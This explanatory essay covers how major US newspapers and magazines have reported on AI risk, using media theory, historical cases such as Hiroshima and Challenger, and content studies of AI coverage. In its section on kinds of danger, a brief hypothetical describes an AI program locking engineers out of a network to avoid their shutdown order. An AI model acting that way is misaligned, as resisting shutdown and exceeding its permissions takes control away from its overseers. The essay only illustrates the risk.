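# How major US newspapers and magazines have covered the risks of artificial intelligence, and why coverage of technology dangers is often thin or late

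## How newsrooms choose which dangers to report and whom to quote

Press coverage of AI risk consists of news reports, opinion essays and magazine features about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause or may cause. US outlets that publish it include The New York Times, The Washington Post and Time magazine. Some critics find this coverage thin and late, while others find it alarmist, too trusting of AI companies, or focused too much on the wrong dangers. Which criticism is fair depends partly on the danger in question, because "AI risk" covers several quite different things.

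### Four kinds of danger

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause. For instance, software that screens job applicants marks women down because it learned from the past hiring of a company that seldom hired them. Misuse is deliberate harm done with an AI tool, as when someone with little training uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a water plant's computers. These categories overlap. For example, a fraudster who clones a voice to trick a pensioner is misusing AI and causing a present harm.

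Loss-of-control risk is the danger that AI systems act against their makers' intentions and that nobody can stop or correct them. For example, a program assigned to keep a computer network running might lock out the engineers because their shutdown order would interrupt its task. Extinction risk, which many writers call existential risk, is the danger that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Many people who forecast this outcome have in mind a far larger loss of control, involving systems more capable than any person.

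Different AI risks produce different kinds of news stories. A reporter can interview a job applicant whom a program rejected, photograph the rejection letter, and perhaps talk to the applicant's lawyer. Human extinction hasn't happened, so it has no victims to interview. A paper can run dozens of stories on biased software and hardly any on loss of control, or it can print famous scientists' warnings about extinction and ignore the people whom a program turned down for work. A single count of "AI risk stories" would hide the difference.

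### Desks, opinion pages and covers

A large US newspaper divides its news staff into desks, such as national and political news, business, technology, science and foreign affairs, each with its own editors. A reporter's standing assignment is a beat, and the AI beat often sits with the technology or business desk. The choice of desk matters a good deal, as coverage of an older technology shows. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) is a content analysis, which means counting the features of articles by fixed rules. It covers 767 articles on genetically modified crops that the Times and the Post printed between 1978 and 2004. The features it counted were frames. A frame is the choice of what a story is about, such as a market, a scientific doubt or a moral question. An article scored 0 for a frame if it was absent, 1 if it was present and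 2 if it led the story.

When two newspapers covered the same crops, business reporters' stories averaged 1.13 for the market frame, compared with 0.49 for science writers' stories. The business reporters' stories averaged 0.14 for ethics, and the science writers' stories averaged 1.30 for scientific uncertainty.

Nisbet and Huge trace part of this to the news peg, the event, document or announcement that gives an editor a reason to run a story now. Science and business writers rely on routine pegs such as a new study, a press conference, a product launch or a merger. Political reporters cover contests that end in a result, such as a vote in Congress, and they are more numerous and have more space to fill. Coverage of a subject can therefore grow quickly once it reaches the political desk. When stem cell research became a political fight in Washington in 2001, the two papers printed nearly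 500 articles on it, a quarter of them by political and general reporters. Coverage of modified crops peaked at 155 articles in 2000, and those reporters wrote about 12 percent of the articles in the peak years. This is weak evidence that the change of desk caused the growth, because the comparison covers only two subjects and the fight itself could have drawn both the political reporters and the extra articles.

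Opinion pages operate separately from the newsroom, commonly under an editor who does not answer to its head. They carry the paper's own editorials, its columnists, readers' letters and essays by outsiders, known as op-eds. In the crop study, guest essays averaged 0.88 for the ethics frame, against 0.20 for news articles. Nisbet and Huge suggest that reporters struggle to tie moral questions to a news event and want to look impartial, so editors leave those questions to the opinion pages, where campaigners are glad to write about them. In 1998 and 1999, letters to the editor made up more than a quarter of everything the two papers printed on the subject.

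A guest essay warning about a technology presents one writer's beliefs, and an outlet can publish it without having a reporter obtain internal memos, ask the company to respond to the accusation or check a month later what changed. A cover story is the strongest way for a magazine to show that a danger is important, but the magazine may run one and assign nobody to follow the subject. In sustained reporting, the same people return to the subject, build up sources and check whether old promises were kept. A count that treats an op-ed, a cover and an investigation equally will therefore overstate the reporting done by the outlet that prints the most essays.

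### The information subsidy

Reporting costs money, and whoever lowers the cost gains some influence over what appears. Gandy (1982) developed this idea, which he called the "information subsidy", in *Beyond Agenda Setting*, a study of how corporations, officials, politicians and consumer advocates use the media to influence policy on science, technology and social services. The subsidy is ready-made material, such as a press release, briefing or demonstration. The Annenberg School for Communication (2024) describes it as a way for organisations with resources to help shape the news.

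A technology reporter might have two days to produce a story when a company offers a demonstration of its new system, half an hour with the chief executive and figures ready for a chart. To find out whether the system is dangerous, the reporter would need several weeks, an independent expert and access that the company controls. Because the demonstration takes far less work to report, it is more likely to be covered, and to be covered in the company's terms.

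When a technology's dangers are still forecasts, the theory predicts that early coverage will include many product launches and few warnings, because there is a product to report on but no disaster yet. It also predicts that warnings will be published when someone packages them as a signed letter, a report with a release date or a leaked file. It does not necessarily predict reassuring coverage, since advocates can also give reporters ready-made material, and so can a company that wants its product to seem frighteningly powerful.

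Campaigners can bring newspapers stories that would be expensive for reporters to uncover themselves. In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that StarLink, a genetically modified maize that US regulators had approved only for animal feed, had got into human food. According to Nisbet and Huge, he sent taco shells to a laboratory, and when the test came back positive he searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be receptive. He chose Marc Kaufman of the Washington Post, who checked the claim with government scientists. The paper ran the story on page two on 18 September.

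Editors throw most subsidies away, however. *Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News*, a study of what one Indianapolis station received over four weeks in 1987, found that less than a quarter of the releases and other offerings passed the first round of selection. Producers and assignment editors kept material from non-profit and interest groups most often, and material from business and government least often. But a local station can drop a press release without consequence, whereas a national reporter who covers a handful of AI companies keeps needing their staff for facts, access and story ideas. This reliance, known as source dependence, ties reporters to companies more strongly than any single handout does.

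### Indexing

Ready-made material helps explain which stories appear. To explain whom they quote, Bennett argued in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990) that news organisations tend to "index" the range of voices in their news and editorials to the range of views in mainstream government debate. In his account, outsiders get quoted when powerful officials disagree and the outsiders share one of their positions, but they mostly go unquoted when officials agree or fall silent. The University of Delaware's *Press Coverage of the News* notes that a teacher's view of the Middle East is just an opinion, but the same view from a senator may make the evening bulletin.

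This can happen without anyone ordering it. Bennett describes indexing as a time-saving rule of thumb that journalists can defend in good conscience because voters elected the officials they quote. He once pressed the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw on why the network had nearly stopped covering El Salvador after 1984. Brokaw replied by asking what the media were supposed to do once Congress had stopped talking about it.

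He tested the idea on the Times's coverage of the contras, the rebels the Reagan administration backed against Nicaragua's government. Two coders read the newspaper's index entries for 2,148 articles and editorials from January 1983 to mid-October 1986, and recorded who expressed an opinion on the policy and which way it leaned. Of 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from US government sources and only 139 from other Americans. Over 17 periods, opposition on the editorial and opinion pages rose and fell with the congressional opposition reported on the news pages. The correlation was 0.63 or 0.76, depending on how he measured opposition on the editorial and opinion pages.

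The hardest test came in 1986, when the White House and its allies accused wavering members of the House of being soft on communism. Opposition from Congress fell from an average of 19 percent of all opinions in the paper to 5 percent, and the Times's editorial opposition fell to the bottom of its earlier range. Yet Harris polls had put public opposition at almost 60 percent on average. Bennett attributed the change to political pressure rather than to Congress and the newspaper both responding sensibly to the same facts, and he noted that articles on the paper's own back pages gave cause for alarm about that pressure. This is a good explanation of that episode, but it covers only one newspaper and one foreign conflict, and he expected indexing to be strongest in military, foreign and economic policy and looser elsewhere.

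Bennett's indexing theory predicts very little debate in the news about a forecast danger as long as nobody powerful disputes the matter, however many scientists are worried. The range of voices should then widen suddenly when senators or agency heads begin to disagree. For AI, it seems reasonable to include company chiefs among these powerful figures, since they hold many of the facts, though this goes beyond what Bennett tested. Where officials have not yet formed clear sides, however, reporters lose their guide and can quote more unusual voices. If Washington has no position on a technology, a lone warning might therefore reach the front page one month and none might appear there the next.

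### The issue-attention cycle

Indexing has little to say about timing beyond the moods of officials. For that the usual starting point is Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, which argued that public attention to a domestic problem follows a cycle that owes more to rising interest and boredom than to changes in the problem itself. Downs set out five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage the condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not.
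2. A dramatic event, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, brings alarm, together with great confidence that society can fix things.
3. People gradually learn what a remedy would cost, and that millions of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
4. They grow discouraged, threatened or bored, and interest declines.
5. The issue enters a long twilight of occasional revivals, though the agencies and programmes that the excitement produced usually survive, and average attention stays above its old level.

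In Downs's account, an issue is prone to the cycle when most people do not suffer from it, when the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when it has no lasting excitement of its own. Modified crops fit the curve fairly well. In the two papers they studied, Nisbet and Huge found one article in 1978, fewer than twenty a year through most of the 1990s, and a peak of 155 in 2000, after StarLink. That peak was low compared with the 774 articles the same papers printed that year on Elián González, the Cuban boy at the centre of a custody fight, and the 463 on faulty Firestone tyres. The StarLink story also broke during a close presidential election. This supports a common criticism of Downs, that he left out the competition between issues for limited space in a newspaper, where one issue's rise tends to push another out.

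Downs's cycle only partly fits a danger that is still a forecast. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse before the public noticed a problem than by the time it did. The reverse may be true of a technology that is still growing more powerful, and the years before the public notices could be the safest. The cycle's dependence on a dramatic event still applies. It predicts that expert warnings will circulate for years without much notice, that coverage will jump after an accident or some vivid substitute for one, and that it will then fall away with the problem unsolved. The decline is perhaps the least certain of these predictions. *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who said that journalists move on unless new events keep drawing them back. AI companies keep releasing new products, which may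 supply such events for a long time.

### Measuring delay

Reporting lag measures how late coverage came. It is the number of days between an event, or its first public trace, and the first story on it in a major US newspaper or magazine.

Suppose a hospital chain's AI scheduling program wrongly cancels several hundred operations on 3 March. A state regulator posts a complaint about the cancellations on its website on 10 March. A trade newsletter reports the complaint on 24 March, and a national newspaper prints its first story on 2 April.

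| Starting point | Date | Lag to 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| The cancelled operations | 3 March | 30 days |
| The regulator's posting | 10 March | 23 days |
| The trade newsletter | 24 March | 9 days |

All three figures are correct. The event stayed out of the national press for 30 days. The 23 days are a fairer basis for criticizing reporters, who could have found the posting, and the nine days measure only how fast they followed another publication. Anyone who quotes a lag should therefore name its starting point. Forecasts have no event to start from, only a series of papers, letters and speeches, so a critic can lengthen the lag by choosing an earlier one.

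StarLink maize shows how much the apparent delay in coverage can depend on the starting date. The Times ran its first article on 23 September 2000, five days after the Post's story and one day after Kraft Foods recalled its taco shells. In late December, news reports revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known as early as 1997 that the maize was in the human food supply. Counting from 1997, the Post's story took roughly three years, though a reporter can hardly be blamed for missing what an agency had not made public.

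Quick coverage does not guarantee close scrutiny either. The Times followed up quickly on the taco shells, but the December revelation did not become a political scandal in the major papers, even though it raised the question of who had known what and when. Nisbet and Huge found that the papers left the story mostly to business and science reporters, who covered it as a matter of industry and regulation.

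## Three earlier technology dangers: atomic radiation, the space shuttle and power lines

The regulators of StarLink maize had information they did not make public. In 1945 the US War Department went much further by hiring the reporter The New York Times relied on to explain the atomic bomb.

### Radiation sickness after Hiroshima

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 killed by blast, heat and radiation. Radiation damages the cells that make new blood, so people with no visible wound could fall ill days or weeks later, bleed and die. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in PBS's *Bombshell* that people already knew by the end of the 1920s that radiation could cause a horrible, wasting death.

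William L. Laurence, a Pulitzer Prize-winning science reporter at the Times, had promoted research into atomic power through the 1930s and earned the nickname "Atomic Bill". In March 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build the bomb, visited the newspaper's offices and asked him to become a special consultant to the War Department. Groves wanted a "suitable newspaperman" to put the science into lay terms, the journalist David Goodman said on WNYC Studios' *Keeping Secrets*. Laurence then visited the project's closed towns in Tennessee, Washington state and New Mexico, and saw the first test explosion. His exclusive articles, published after the bombing, helped to shape what Americans thought of the weapon, according to History News Network's *A Star Times Reporter was Paid by Government Agencies He Covered*. This access was an unusually generous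 information subsidy, given to a reporter who was by then working for the department he covered.

Wilfred Burchett, an Australian journalist outside this arrangement, wrote the first widely read account of the sickness. He travelled to Hiroshima without a military escort, and the Daily Express in London printed his dispatch on 5 September under the headline "The Atomic Plague". He described hospital patients who had escaped injury in the explosion but were dying of something their doctors could not treat.

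Four days later Groves took about thirty reporters to the test site in New Mexico, where the army had exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July. Democracy Now!'s *Hiroshima Cover-Up* presents the tour as his answer to Burchett, but the idea predated Burchett's dispatch. Two weeks before the tour, President Truman's press secretary, Charles Ross, had suggested such a visit to the War Department "in view of continuing propaganda from Japan", according to *When New York Times Reporter Was Chief Propagandist for Atomic Bomb* (2020). Japanese reports of radiation deaths were already worrying the White House in August, and Burchett's dispatch made them harder to dismiss.

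Laurence went on the tour, and his story ran on the front page of the Times on 12 September, after military censors held it for three days. *U.S. Atom Bomb Site Belies Tokyo Tales* (Laurence, 1945) reported in a subheading that tests in New Mexico confirmed "that blast, and not radiation, took toll". It quoted Groves as saying that if the Japanese claim of deaths from radiation was true, "the number was very small". Groves added that any such deaths came from rays emitted during the explosion, not from radiation present afterwards.

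That last remark revealed the story's weakness. The instruments in New Mexico measured the radiation left in the ground 55 days after a test, at a site where nobody had been living under the bomb. Most of the people who fell sick in Hiroshima had received their dose during the explosion. Groves had a fair case that little radiation lingered, but that did not show how many people had been poisoned by radiation from the burst itself, which killed thousands.

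Other officials backed him. *Atomic Bill* (2025) reports that General Thomas Farrell toured the ruins of Hiroshima and wrongly claimed that radiation had killed only a handful of people, and that Groves privately called the Japanese accounts a "hoax". Groves later told Congress that radiation was "a very pleasant way to die". Within days of the Times story, the government also sent US editors a notice asking them to restrict reporting on the bomb's effects in the two cities and to submit articles for review, according to Literary Hub's *After Hiroshima and Nagasaki*.

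Bennett's indexing would predict much of this, since nobody powerful in Washington was disputing what Groves said. But the army also censored coverage, and it is hard to separate the effect of its orders from that of reporters' habits. One American, the Black war correspondent Charles Loeb, did get the story into print. The National Negro Publishers Association distributed his articles to papers across the country. His page-one account, which Transcend describes, contradicted the War Department by reporting that bursts of deadly radiation had sickened and killed Hiroshima's residents. The large white-owned papers could easily ignore the part of the press he wrote for.

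The full account in a major US magazine came the next summer, when The New Yorker gave its whole issue of 31 August 1946 to John Hersey's "Hiroshima". It followed six survivors (a clerk, a widow, two doctors and two clergymen) from the morning of the bomb through the illnesses of the following months. Hersey had gone to Japan and based the article on what survivors told him. The army's view of radiation, which had led the news in September 1945, was a minor part of it.

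| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing, 6 August 1945 | Burchett's dispatch, 5 September 1945 | 30 |
| Bombing, 6 August 1945 | Laurence's denial, 12 September 1945 | 37 |
| Burchett's dispatch, 5 September 1945 | Hersey's "Hiroshima", 31 August 1946 | 360 |
| Bombing, 6 August 1945 | Hersey's "Hiroshima", 31 August 1946 | 390 |

By the strict definition of reporting lag, the delay was at most 37 days, because the Times ran a story about radiation sickness on 12 September. But that front-page story presented reports of the illness as enemy propaganda, and the strict definition counts even a denial as coverage. The 390 days to Hersey's article are a better guide to when a large American readership could learn what the illness was like. Laurence's case also suggests that expertise alone does not prevent poor coverage. He had followed nuclear fission since its discovery in December 1938,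 when almost no other reporter paid attention, so he was as well equipped as any journalist in the country to see the gap in Groves's argument.

### The space shuttle before the Challenger accident

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven, including the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe. One of its two solid rocket boosters had failed. The boosters were built like stacked metal cans full of fuel, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) explains, and lift-off tended to pull the cans slightly apart where they joined. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, but the cold stiffened the rubber and hot gas got past the rings.

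*Reporting through the lens of the past* (Edy and Daradanova, 2006) says that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for more than a year that the O-ring seals often partly failed and that a complete failure would badly damage or destroy the shuttle. Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly* (2012) looks back on the career of Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who put his fears in an internal memo about six months before the accident. In August 1985, senior officials at NASA headquarters received a briefing on the history of the problem. The presidential commission that investigated the accident judged the briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight.

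The last warning came on the evening of 27 January, when Thiokol's engineers told NASA's booster managers by telephone that the next morning would be by far the coldest launch ever. The company at first recommended a delay. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the NASA officials, after five postponements, pushed back and said the engineers could not prove the rings would fail. Edy and Daradanova point out that this departed sharply from NASA's own rules, which required contractors to certify that the shuttle was safe to fly. The NASA managers were instead asking for evidence that it was unsafe, and the engineers had none because no shuttle had flown in such cold. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

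One reporter at the launch site, writing for CBS News, recalls that "none of us knew" about the argument of the night before, and that most reporters did not know a seal failure could cause a catastrophic burn-through. Twelve days after the accident, the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Reportedly Was Told of Peril in Rocket Boosters* relayed what The New York Times had found in internal agency documents. The documents warned that failed seals could cause the loss of "vehicle, mission and crew", and still listed the seals as a concern in December 1985. Three weeks after the accident, a Thiokol engineer told a radio reporter that he should have done more.

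So the press could reasonably claim ignorance about the seals, but less so about the shuttle's safety in general, since much about that was public. Biddle, a critic of the press's space coverage, points to extensive testimony to Congress and other expert comment on problems in the programme during those years. *Lost in Space*, Gregg Easterbrook's review of two books on the accident, describes a countdown on 6 January 1986 that computers stopped with 31 seconds to go. An operator's error had drained some 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia, which could not have reached space with what remained. The press barely mentioned the incident. By Easterbrook's count, something had gone seriously wrong more than half of the 27 times shuttle engines had been lit.

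Television did cover the delays. When wind and a faulty hatch stopped Challenger on 27 January, Dan Rather opened the CBS evening news with "yet another costly, red-faces-all-around space shuttle launch delay", and Peter Jennings on ABC said that a flawless lift-off had "proved too much of a challenge for Challenger". Easterbrook's explanation is that delays are easy to report, since anybody can spot one without technical knowledge and nobody will argue that delays are good. He suggests that the networks could as easily have told viewers that NASA had put safety ahead of publicity. The jibes gave NASA no encouragement to postpone again, but it would be too much to say that they caused the launch.

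Several critics blamed the failure on reporters' admiration for NASA. The best known, William Boot, argued in "NASA and the Spellbound Press" (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 1986) that space reporters, dazzled by the agency's reputation for technical brilliance, had spared it the scrutiny that might have drawn attention to the shuttle's safety. In *Selling Science* (1990), a study based on press articles and interviews, the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin found the same admiration in the coverage. Before the accident, journalists had called the shuttle "an airline service to the heavens" and "the ultimate technology park". She traced this to reporters' reliance on NASA's publicity office and their habit of identifying with the people they covered. One science writer told her that he got "to sit at the feet of the most luminous minds in the US".

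NASA planned to fly a journalist on the shuttle in autumn 1986, and Los Angeles Times (1986) reported 1,703 applications. One finalist was Kathy Sawyer of the Washington Post, who was at the launch site on 28 January covering a space story for the first time. She later said that the press and public had become "a trifle bored" with the shuttle, according to NDTV's *We've Lost 'Em, God Bless 'Em* (2016). Biddle reads the Post's choice of a newcomer as a sign of complacency. Boredom and awe had much the same effect on coverage, because editors who thought launches were routine had little reason to assign an investigator, and reporters who were thrilled by them had little wish to investigate.

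The Los Angeles Times' *Media Mass for Shuttle Launch* reports 500 journalists at the launch, while Time's *Covering the Awful Unexpected* reports about 800, roughly five times as many as for the previous flight. The extra journalists came because of the teacher rather than any doubt about the rockets.

NASA also made independent reporting difficult. According to a passage Easterbrook quotes, its ground rules forbade reporters from arranging their own interviews with people working on the programme. Malcolm McConnell, who covered space for Reader's Digest and wrote one of the books under review, defended his colleagues on these grounds but admitted that they had failed to question what they were given. Easterbrook thinks McConnell felt partly to blame for the seven deaths. Ten years later, another reporter wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *The Day Reality Rained Down* that NASA had become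 "intoxicated by its own public relations" and had sold the shuttle as a "space bus" that would make leaving the Earth routine.

A science writer admitted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Too caught up in NASA's PR glow?* that some full-time space reporters had warned of trouble in the shuttle programme, but that writers who covered space as one subject among many did not take them seriously enough. Those writers were busy with the spectacular pictures that robot craft were sending back from the outer planets.

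After the Challenger accident, the press criticized both NASA and its own coverage. Nelkin quotes reporters who accused themselves of accepting "spoon-fed news". Easterbrook credits a small group with breaking real stories, including William Broad, Stuart Diamond and David Sanger at The New York Times, three reporters at The Orlando Sentinel and Mark Thompson at the Knight-Ridder papers. He found most other follow-up coverage "remarkably timid and shallow".

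News organisations promised to watch NASA more closely, but mostly did not. *Taking a Walk on Space* (Heyboer, 2003) quotes a Florida television reporter who said that the extra coverage "all dropped away in a number of years", which fits Downs's attention cycle. Only four journalists attended the shuttle Columbia crew's last press conference from orbit in January 2003. Very few outlets had covered the testimony of Richard Blomberg, the former chairman of NASA's advisory board, who told a House subcommittee the previous spring that he had never been so worried about shuttle safety. Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 with seven people aboard, and five days later attendance at NASA's briefings had fallen by nearly two-thirds.

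### Power lines and cancer

A reporter who had learned from Hiroshima and Challenger to distrust official reassurance could have badly misjudged the risk of power lines. Researchers first raised the alarm. Nancy Wertheimer, an epidemiologist, and her colleague Ed Leeper linked power lines in Denver to leukaemia in children. In 1987 a study by another epidemiologist, David Savitz, concluded that the lines' electromagnetic fields made children living nearby twice as likely as other children to develop cancer.

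Paul Brodeur brought the idea to a national readership in three New Yorker articles on 12, 19 and 26 June 1989. He had strong credentials. In Frontline's *Currents of Fear* (1995) he introduced himself as the journalist who first alerted the country to the danger of asbestos, which was real. He consulted specialists, and the magazine's fact-checkers went through his work, according to Microwave News' *Paul Brodeur*, a sympathetic account in a newsletter on radiation. Two books followed, in 1989 and 1993. Reason's *Shock Journalism* (1995), a hostile piece by a writer with a rival book, argues that The New Yorker's reputation is what set him apart from the tabloids.

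Part of his case rested on clusters, places where an unusual number of people had cancer. The Wilson Quarterly's *Electromagnetism Unplugged* mentions two near electrical substations, one on a Connecticut street and one among the staff of a California school. Clusters like these are persuasive to read about but weak as evidence, because a country with many thousands of streets will have some with several cancer cases by chance, and a few of those will be near a substation. To learn whether the substation matters, a researcher has to choose the streets before looking at who became ill, then compare them with similar streets elsewhere.

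Brodeur claimed that experts disagreed with him because specialists from leading medical schools and several federal departments had colluded with the electricity industry to hide the danger. The reviewer in the Los Angeles Times' *A Link Between Power Lines and Cancer?* (1993) was convinced only that Brodeur believed this. The trouble with such a theory is that nothing could count against it, because every reassuring study becomes further evidence of a cover-up.

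Frontline showed parents who were mapping local cancer cases and came across Brodeur's work while reading about magnetic fields. The alarm led citizens' groups to fight new power plants and lines, and homeowners to sue over illness and lost property value. Reducing fields in residential areas cost millions of dollars. Congress asked for an authoritative answer, and the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, set up a 16-member committee that worked on the question for three years.

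The committee reported on 31 October 1996, more than seven years after the first article. It had examined over 500 studies from 17 years of research. Its press release, which Scientific American reprinted, said "no clear, convincing evidence" showed that the fields in people's homes threatened their health. NBC reported the result that evening as "very reassuring".

This finding was narrower than the headline version. A reviewer in Physics and Society (1997) noted that scientists cannot prove that cancer from power lines is impossible, only that nobody has established a link. Some of the studies still showed a statistical association with childhood leukaemia, without an agreed cause. The Week's *Retro Report looks at America's persistent panic over power lines and cancer* describes it as possibly a small correlation with a rare disease. Savitz himself later said it was "quite questionable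 whether these fields cause leukemia at all". John Moulder, a radiation biologist interviewed for Retro Report's *Power Line Fears*, said that in 20 years of looking, nobody had found any way for the fields to affect cells or animals.

Microwave News (2014) disputes this ending. It blames the lack of progress on too little money for follow-up studies, even where earlier results were promising, and accuses the Times of siding with "industry denialists". The complaint has some force against claims that the question is closed, but it does little to support the original alarm. An effect as large as a doubled risk of childhood cancer should have become clearer as studies accumulated, and it did not. *A Fresh Look at Power Lines, Cancer and the Dread-to-Risk Ratio* (2014), the Times retrospective that the newsletter criticized, reports that increasingly close study failed to find a pervasive threat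 to public health.

The New Yorker still had good reason to cover the subject in 1989, because qualified researchers had published worrying results and readers were entitled to hear about them. But Brodeur was at fault for overstating the certainty of early findings and for alleging a conspiracy.

### Officials, awe and false alarms

Officials misled the public about radiation in 1945, and NASA's managers ignored their own engineers in 1986. In 1996, however, a committee commissioned by the government gave the most reliable account available of the risks of power lines. Reporters who always trusted official sources, or always distrusted them, would therefore have been wrong at least once. The cases differed in whether outsiders could check the evidence. Groves controlled the test site, the instruments, the censors and the reporter, and NASA kept the seal documents in its files. The Research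 Council's committee worked largely from studies that critics could read and dispute, as some did.

Awe played a part in coverage of the bomb and the shuttle. Nelkin argues that when reporters describe a technology as a frontier that pioneers must conquer, readers infer that they should leave the experts alone, but that when reporters describe it as out of control, readers look for regulation. Power lines inspired no awe, but they fit the second description, with an invisible force, sick children and a secretive industry. Dread made one conclusion feel natural to Brodeur's readers before anyone had weighed the evidence, roughly as admiration had for Laurence's readers.

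The false alarm about power lines cost money and caused years of worry, and the correction did not undo the damage. Retro Report found that the fear persisted long after 1996, in a television advertisement for a property website that presented power lines as something a home-buyer would want to know about. The seven deaths on Challenger were a worse loss than the worry about power lines, but it is far from certain that tougher reporting would have saved the crew, whereas the power-line scare clearly drew on Brodeur's articles.

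Journalists also use the last danger to interpret the next one. Before Brodeur wrote about power lines he had covered asbestos, where industry really had concealed a hazard, and he looked for another cover-up. Edy and Daradanova studied NASA's seven briefings in the five days from the loss of Columbia, and found that nearly a quarter of reporters' questions drew on Challenger. Reporters asked whether engineers had raised doubts and whether managers had listened. This let them press officials about an explanation that NASA had not supplied, and reports that engineers had been alarmed by debris striking the wing suggest that it was worth pursuing. Edy and Daradanova also warn that reporters who expect the old accident to repeat itself may overlook what is new, and in 2003 reporters' memory of Challenger led them to focus on NASA's management rather than the mechanical cause.

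## How much AI risk the papers have printed, and which risks

Critics of the coverage of radiation, the shuttle and power lines argued mostly from particular stories. Since 2016, several groups of researchers have also sampled major US newspapers' coverage of AI and classified it by fixed rules. They disagree about whether the papers leaned towards hype, fear or balance, and much of the disagreement comes from what each group chose to count.

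### The volume of coverage

The longest record covers The New York Times. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) collected more than three million articles the newspaper published between January 1986 and May 2016. They kept every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", some 8,000 in all, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them.

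AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell from 1987, when the industry was failing to deliver on its promises, to a low in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear but note that the rise followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, California. Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting.

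Other counts show the growth several years later. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five newspapers for the phrase "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to September 2018 and found very few articles before 2015. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles in the Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. The number of articles stayed minimal until 2015, peaked in 2019, dipped, and surged in 2023 after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

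These results are compatible because the studies counted different things. Fast and Horvitz could count an article about household gadgets if it had a single paragraph about a robot vacuum cleaner. Vicsek and colleagues counted an article only if the database they searched listed AI among its main subjects. Together, the counts suggest that passing mentions of AI became common well before articles mainly about AI did.

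Counts of coverage also depend on how carefully researchers clean their data. Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, searched the Times and the Post from 1985 to 2020 for articles on AI and automation and retrieved 43,732. After they removed duplicates and very short articles, 10,089 were left, so the first figure overstated the coverage more than fourfold.

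Chuan and colleagues report 2,485 articles, although their figures for the five papers add up to 2,211. They found 1,475 articles in the Times and 155 in the Post. The Post is unlikely to have published only a tenth as much as the Times. Vicsek and colleagues later found 48 articles in the Post and 60 in the Times in a single year, so the databases may account for some of the gap. Chuan and colleagues sampled each paper in proportion to its total, so most of the articles in their study of "American newspapers" come from the Times.

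### Optimists, pessimists and The Wall Street Journal

Until 2020 the studies mostly found more hope than worry. Fast and Horvitz had workers rate each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and articles that averaged above the midpoint outnumbered those below it by two or three to one over the thirty years. The measure is rough, because only 70 percent of the workers agreed on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic, and a slightly optimistic article counted as much as a very optimistic one.

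Chuan and colleagues had three graduate students read 399 complete articles. About 53 percent mentioned at least one benefit and 48 percent at least one risk, but the balance varied widely by subject. Of the 143 articles mainly about business and the economy, 51 discussed only benefits and 15 only risks. Of the 25 mainly about ethics, three discussed only benefits and 12 only risks. Business was the most common main subject, at 35 percent of the sample, so the newspapers' choice of subject made the overall tone more positive. Ethics appeared in 8 percent of articles in 2017 and 27 percent in 2018, and negative articles also became more common in 2018.

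Cools and colleagues read 1,039 articles, every tenth one in their collection, and derived ten frames from them, ranging from "Gate to heaven" to "Frankenstein monster". They also found more optimism than pessimism. The three most common frames were "Helping hand", in which AI assists people, "Shortcoming", in which it fails at its task, and "Conflict", in which people adopt it reluctantly to cut costs or speed up work.

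The data in these three studies end in 2016, 2018 and 2020, so none of them shows how the news changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The close reading by Vicsek and colleagues also ends a few months before that release. It covers 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022 that mentioned AI in the headline or first paragraph. Three trained students coded each article for 40 features, including whether it dwelt more on AI's drawbacks or its benefits.

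| Paper | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 58% |
| All three | 208 | 37% | 46% |
| Post and Times only | 108 | 46% | 34% |

The last row, calculated from the others, reverses the overall result. Coverage in the three papers leaned towards benefits only because nearly half of the articles came from the Journal, which writes for investors. Readers of the Post or the Times would have seen more critical coverage than the combined figure implies.

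Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, found something similar when they used software to score the tone of 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the Times, the British newspaper The Guardian, and the technology outlets Wired and Gizmodo. The Times, with 454 of the articles, had the most negative average tone of the four, though the differences were small. Coverage grew more critical over the decade.

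### Which dangers appeared

Fears of losing control of AI were rare in the Times for most of these years. Fast and Horvitz found them in 231 paragraphs over three decades, about eight a year and less than 3 percent of the paragraphs they examined. But by the mid-2010s the share of AI articles that raised the fear had more than tripled since the 1980s. They also trained software on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where they found a similar rise, which is some evidence that the Times was following a wider mood.

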